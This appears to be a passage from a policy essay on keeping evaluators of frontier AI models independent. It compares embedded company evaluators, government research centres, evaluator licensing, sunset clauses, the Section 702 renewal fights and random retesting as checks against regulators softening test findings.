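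OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings appear. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use. But a model may stay at the frontier for only a few months, so if the delay is long, customers might not learn about a problem until they have moved on to the next model.

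OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, meant to limit the revolving door between evaluators and the company. Money is less of a concern in Transluce's case, since OpenAI provides computing power and workspace but no payment. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so bad news will reach people other than the company's managers, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

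Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

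Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is reassuring, but an evaluator that knows OpenAI might make another offer still has a potential conflict of interest.

These arrangements leave far more control with the firm than the new system in Gujarat does, because the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what it can see. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's results.

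### Research centres as cleared assessors

None of these evaluators can see the NSA's threshold or its test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing outside experts into the government's process. It points out that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and makes the final decision on which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors.

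Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Universities or non-profits run these centres on long-term government contracts. The proposal suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and working relationships with the agencies that do the testing. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

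The centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This gives them an advantage over any evaluator that a developer chooses. The proposal compares its last step to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, where outside assessors examine a service and agencies decide whether to use it. But cloud companies usually hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, much as polluters did in Gujarat, so AI testing should copy only the division of roles.

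The centres are much less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already funds the centres on the list. The NSA sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal rules require such centres to act objectively and independently, but they also limit each agreement to five years, after which the sponsor reviews it and may end it. A centre that embarrassed the NSA would have reason to worry about the next review.

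These assessors could therefore catch honest mistakes and make it harder for a developer to influence the result, but they would be a weak check on an agency that had decided to be lenient. The government employed capable cost analysts on the navy's A-12 programme, but senior officials ignored them.

The government could make the centres more independent without losing their expertise. The Energy Department, which doesn't oversee the NSA, sponsors several national laboratories with staff who have security clearances. A laboratory could send its findings to a congressional committee at the same time as to the NSA, so nobody could quietly suppress them. But some of these laboratories use developers' models and would need to disclose those ties.

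### How the Pentagon weakened its own evaluator

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation shows that even a legal guarantee may not protect an internal evaluator. Congress created the office in 1983, despite the Pentagon's opposition, because members suspected the armed services were testing their own weapons too gently. The Senate must confirm the director, who reports directly to the defense secretary. The office must report to Congress on a major weapon's tests before full production begins.

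These rules make the director independent of the people who buy weapons and provide a way to reach Congress without going through them. But the defense secretary still controls the office's staff. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 46 and ended the office's contractor support, though the office kept its legal duties. He called the work he was cutting redundant or not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

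The cut doesn't prove capture. Press reports noted that it followed the office's decision to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, but the timing alone can't establish why Hegseth acted or whether contractors wanted the cut. An understaffed evaluator may also remain honest but miss more problems. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because a short list of problems can result from either a good weapon or a hurried test.

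The office's public reports had already become less informative. In January 2022, it kept some details of its annual report for a restricted edition that the public couldn't read. Congress could still read and act on those details, but independent analysts had less material to use in challenging the Pentagon.

An AI evaluator inside the government would need its budget and staff protected, as well as its reporting line. CAISI has less protection than the weapons testers, since its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluators inside companies, who may achieve little if they have too few resources or nobody acts on their findings.

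### Licences for evaluators

A government could also license evaluators. It could require them to have technical skill, bar them from investing in developers and revoke the licence of any that hid a finding. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would not require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web. A developer might then be able to satisfy the law with an inexperienced or friendly evaluator.

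Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft a reworked FRONTIER Act, tougher on some points and softer on others. He doubted it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would at least see an auditor's full report.

Licensing evaluators doesn't remove the conflict of interest created when the companies they evaluate pay them. In 1975, American financial regulators began to recognise certain credit rating agencies officially, which made those agencies' grades more valuable. Companies could still choose and pay the agencies, and before the 2008 crisis the recognised agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. In 2010, the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate such securities, which would have been closer to the system in Gujarat, but the final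 law ordered a study instead.

Officials who license evaluators can also abuse that power. They could protect a developer by refusing a licence to its toughest critic, or act against a developer they disliked by approving only evaluators who shared their view. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make either kind of bias easier to spot.

To apply the Gujarat reforms to AI, Congress could charge developers a fee, put the money in a central fund and draw a licensed evaluator by lot for each review. A second team would repeat the tests from a random sample of reviews. Suppose it repeats one review in five and always notices a softened finding. An evaluator who softens a finding in one review has an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, but one who does it in five reviews has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). Even a fairly small number of checks could therefore expose repeated leniency,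 which matters most for detecting capture.

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign among them by lottery, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and several of them already work with more than one developer. If a lottery kept choosing the same two or three groups, developers would know which evaluators to build friendly relationships with.

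## Do expiry dates force a real review?

A disclosure rule or an independent evaluator may work well at first and then weaken as officials and developers get used to it. Legislators can add an expiry date, known as a sunset rule, so that someone has to review the arrangement. In secret AI testing, the expiry date could apply to the government's power to restrict models, the testing programme itself, or the secrecy of a particular record.

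Letting a power expire mainly protects developers. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it kept the power to withdraw access again. If that power had lapsed after 90 days, officials would have had less to threaten the company with. But an agency captured by a developer wouldn't want to use the power anyway, and the developer would welcome its expiry.

If the whole programme has an expiry date, the agency must persuade legislators to renew it, who can ask how the agency has treated each developer. However, a captured agency can expect the companies it has favoured to speak up for it. When a record stops being secret, outsiders can check the agency's work without waiting for a vote. Capture is then more likely to be detected, but the prospect of detection deters officials only if the record comes out while they still have something to lose.

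### What American states learned

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976 and that 36 states had some version by 1982. Under a typical law, a state board or agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review by auditors or legislative staff. Many of these boards license a profession whose members often sit on them, so capture is an obvious worry.

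The advocacy group Common Cause counted 271 boards and agencies that states had closed in the first six years. Kearney (1990), in *Sunset*, put the total at only 325 by January 1989, so most of the closures seem to have come early. Kearney surveyed the states that had adopted these laws and concluded that the many changes they made to agencies mattered more than the closures.

In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected the results of 505 later reviews in 11 states. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws under review, or 21 per cent. Without Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, the figure was 11 per cent.

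| State | Period | Reviews | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29 per cent |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18 per cent |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6 per cent |
| Eight other states | 2007–2014 | 105 | 8 | 8 per cent |

Many states gave up. In a 2001 survey, 32 of the 45 states that replied had tried sunset reviews, and half of those had dropped them, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). South Carolina stopped in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained from closing programmes. Alabama's legislature had taken on more reviews than it could do seriously. (Baugus and Bose list only five states that had repealed their laws by 2010, so the two counts probably define a sunset process differently.)

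Texas kept its system partly because it seemed to save money. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose estimated that the Texas reviews cost $28.6 million and saved $783.7 million over 27 years. Such estimates depend on guesses about what the state would otherwise have spent. Jonathan Waller compared government spending per person across states and found that those with sunset laws spent slightly less, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

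Texas legislators also valued the power the reviews gave them. Carl Parker, a state senator, said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive. With a sunset review coming, "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". The threat was credible because Texas had let the board that regulated dentists expire when it wouldn't accept a compromise legislators wanted. A state commission also does the reviews with its own staff, so legislators don't have to rely on what an agency chooses to tell them.

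Some of the resulting changes could reduce capture. In several states, the threat of closure made boards more willing to accept members from outside the profession. But *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and more support from the groups they serve could easily resist change. If so, sunset reviews may have the least effect on the most captured agencies.

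More recent research also suggests that an expiry date alone does little to force a real review. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that expiry dates become "symbolic deadlines" unless legislators review the agency intensively and the agency will really lapse if they do nothing.

### Better information or more lobbying

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best-known case for laws that expire. Legislators who face a new risk have to act before they understand it. If their first law is temporary, they must decide again later, when they should know more. One of Gersen's examples is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed as a temporary measure after the September 2001 attacks. An industry that wants a renewal also has a reason to show legislators evidence that the law works.

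This argument seems to suit AI, where a sensible threshold may be out of date within months. But Rebecca Kysar, also a law professor, argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that expiry dates don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Legislators won't learn much about a programme just by waiting if nobody collects the evidence or shows it to them.

Opponents of expiry dates also object that every renewal gives companies a new chance to lobby. A five-year law needs a new majority every five years, while a permanent law needs defending only when someone tries to repeal or weaken it. Legislators may like frequent renewals because they can collect donations from companies that fear a lapse, a form of rent extraction.

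Baugus and Bose expected state sunset reviews to be mainly a way to extract such favours, but they found only weak evidence of this. In 20 of the 25 states with available information, the committees that made the decisions were no more partisan than the legislature as a whole, and in 21 the party leaders weren't involved. These signs are indirect. They didn't check whether donations rose before a review, which would be a much better test.

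### Renewing the drug industry's fees

The current law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires on 30 September 2027. Congress can't credibly threaten to let it lapse, because the agency would lose the money that pays for most of its drug reviews.

Legislators also join the process late. The FDA first negotiates a "commitment letter" with the industry, which sets out the agency's deadlines and other promises for the next five years. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says that the latest letter took more than a year of negotiations with companies and consultations with other groups. The FDA published it in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, which leaves legislators about eight and a half months.

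Patient and consumer groups had a smaller part. In April 2026, FDA officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement, and some groups raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA meeting summary, 2026). A month later, the agency held a half-hour meeting to confirm that its negotiations with industry were over (separate FDA meeting summary, 2026). An executive from the trade group BIO was scheduled to present proposed changes alongside FDA officials at the public meeting in September (FDA, *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, 2026).

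Business groups have used the renewal to ask for more than funding. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Congress to renew the fees well before they expire and warned that a lapse would slow reviews. It also complained that the FDA rejects too many applications it later approves, and supported an outside assessment of how the agency handles first applications.

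This is good evidence that renewals invite lobbying, but not that lobbying made the law worse. The Chamber also backed a promise that the FDA would comment on a drug's label one to two months before its deadline. Reviewers have complained about rushing to finish labels, so this change might make drugs safer as well as please companies.

The renewal forces officials to review the programme in detail every five years, and outsiders can read the proposed letter before Congress votes. But the review mostly covers how well the FDA serves applicants. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reported that the review goals for new drugs would stay the same, although research had linked approvals just before the deadline to later safety problems.

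### A surveillance law that expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a closer parallel to AI testing, because Congress has to judge a programme that is largely classified. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

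Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. It has generally changed the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2024, Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches and banned the collection of messages that only mention a target. But it also expanded the range of companies the government can order to help with surveillance.

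FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Pressure from the approaching renewals may be part of the reason. However, Goitein told the Senate that the FBI didn't track the searches it made with one of its tools, so the true number is unknown (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026). Goitein works for the Brennan Center, which wants Congress to require a warrant for these searches.

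Her testimony describes two more serious failures. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before it looked at Americans' data in certain criminal investigations, and the FBI never complied. The government has also refused to give legislators even a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications it collects. Congress renewed the law in 2024 anyway.

Congress finally let section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, after a short extension from April, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked. Democrats turned against a renewal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to an unrelated voting bill.

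The surveillance continued after the law lapsed, because a court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets such orders run until they expire. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to declassify the March order within 15 days. It apparently hadn't done so by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

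The current approval of Section 702 runs until 17 March 2027. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds had described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act by then because he expects "a very different 702" otherwise. On 12 November, Demand Progress announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defence bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Congress hadn't settled the question by 18 November.

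The expiry date has given reformers some power. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). But legislators still depend on the agencies to explain what intelligence would be lost if section 702 expired. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. Most legislators can't check how much of that information the agencies could have got another way.

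Congress would know even less about AI testing than it does about section 702 surveillance. A court reviews the section 702 programme each year, and Congress also has published statistics, an inspector general's report and some declassified court opinions. Executive Order 14409 requires nothing similar for tests of AI models.

### Why 25 years is too long

Classified records already have expiry dates. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, records of permanent historical value generally lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25. If the seven-page AI testing framework of July 2026 is classified and falls under this rule, it will stay classified until 31 December 2051.

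Agencies can also exempt some records so that they stay classified for longer, for example if release would reveal intelligence methods still in use, American code-making or code-breaking, or current weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. An agency could argue that a set of hacking tests fits any of these grounds. Exempt records can stay classified for 50 years, and some for 75.

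Declassifying a record doesn't always make it public. The Freedom of Information Act separately protects a developer's trade secrets. It also protects internal deliberations for 25 years, and that protection alone could keep a memo arguing against a model's release secret for that long.

Keeping a spy's name secret for 25 years may be reasonable, but that is too long for an AI test result. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, it will have released about 50 more by the time the result comes out. A tester who softened a finding will probably have retired by then, with little left to lose, so even the certainty of being found out would hardly deter anyone.

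Under the 2009 order, officials who classify information are supposed to choose an earlier date or event for declassifying it where they can. A model's score could be declassified when the model is released or when the flaws that testers found are fixed, while the tasks stayed secret for as long as they were useful to attackers. But a captured agency would choose a late event. Congress could instead set a default limit of, say, six months on the secrecy of scores and decisions, and require the agency to justify any extension to a committee.

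### When officials don't report

De Mooy would require an agency that fails to report on its AI reviews to keep a public log of any waivers or extensions it receives. If the failures continue, she suggests "a sunset or reauthorization trigger", which would send the question back to legislators.

This would be better than a polite request, like the one for the surveillance court's order. It would also be fairer than a fixed expiry date, because an agency that reported properly wouldn't have to campaign for its survival every few years.

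Congress never passed a law creating the testing framework, so it has nothing to renew. The president can change or end the framework at any time, and could easily remove an expiry date set by executive order. For an expiry date to force a review by Congress, Congress would first have to put the framework into law or attach conditions to its funding.

Ending the programme because officials hadn't filed their reports might also punish the wrong people. The public would lose the protection of testing, while a developer with a dangerous model would avoid a review. An agency that wanted to please developers might let the programme lapse on purpose. It would be safer for a missed report to end the secrecy instead. The dates, scores and decisions for each model could become public automatically, and a cleared committee could receive the rest.

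The bills that De Mooy mentions would give legislators some of the evidence they need for a renewal. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. But these notices would cover AI incidents, and a softened test result doesn't cause one straight away, if at all.

A trigger also does nothing about a misleading report that arrives on time. Suppose the testing programme comes up for renewal after 20 reviews, and legislators think there is a 20 per cent chance that officials softened two of the findings. The agency reports that it did all 20 carefully, and the developers agree. Both would say this even if officials had softened the findings, so legislators should still think the chance is 20 per cent.

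Now suppose cleared evaluators retest five of the 20 models at random and always recognise a softened finding. If officials softened two, the evaluators have about a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one:

1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.45

If the retests find nothing, legislators can lower their estimate from 20 per cent to about 12. Retesting all 20 models would settle the question, but voting on the programme every year without any retests would leave their estimate at 20 per cent.
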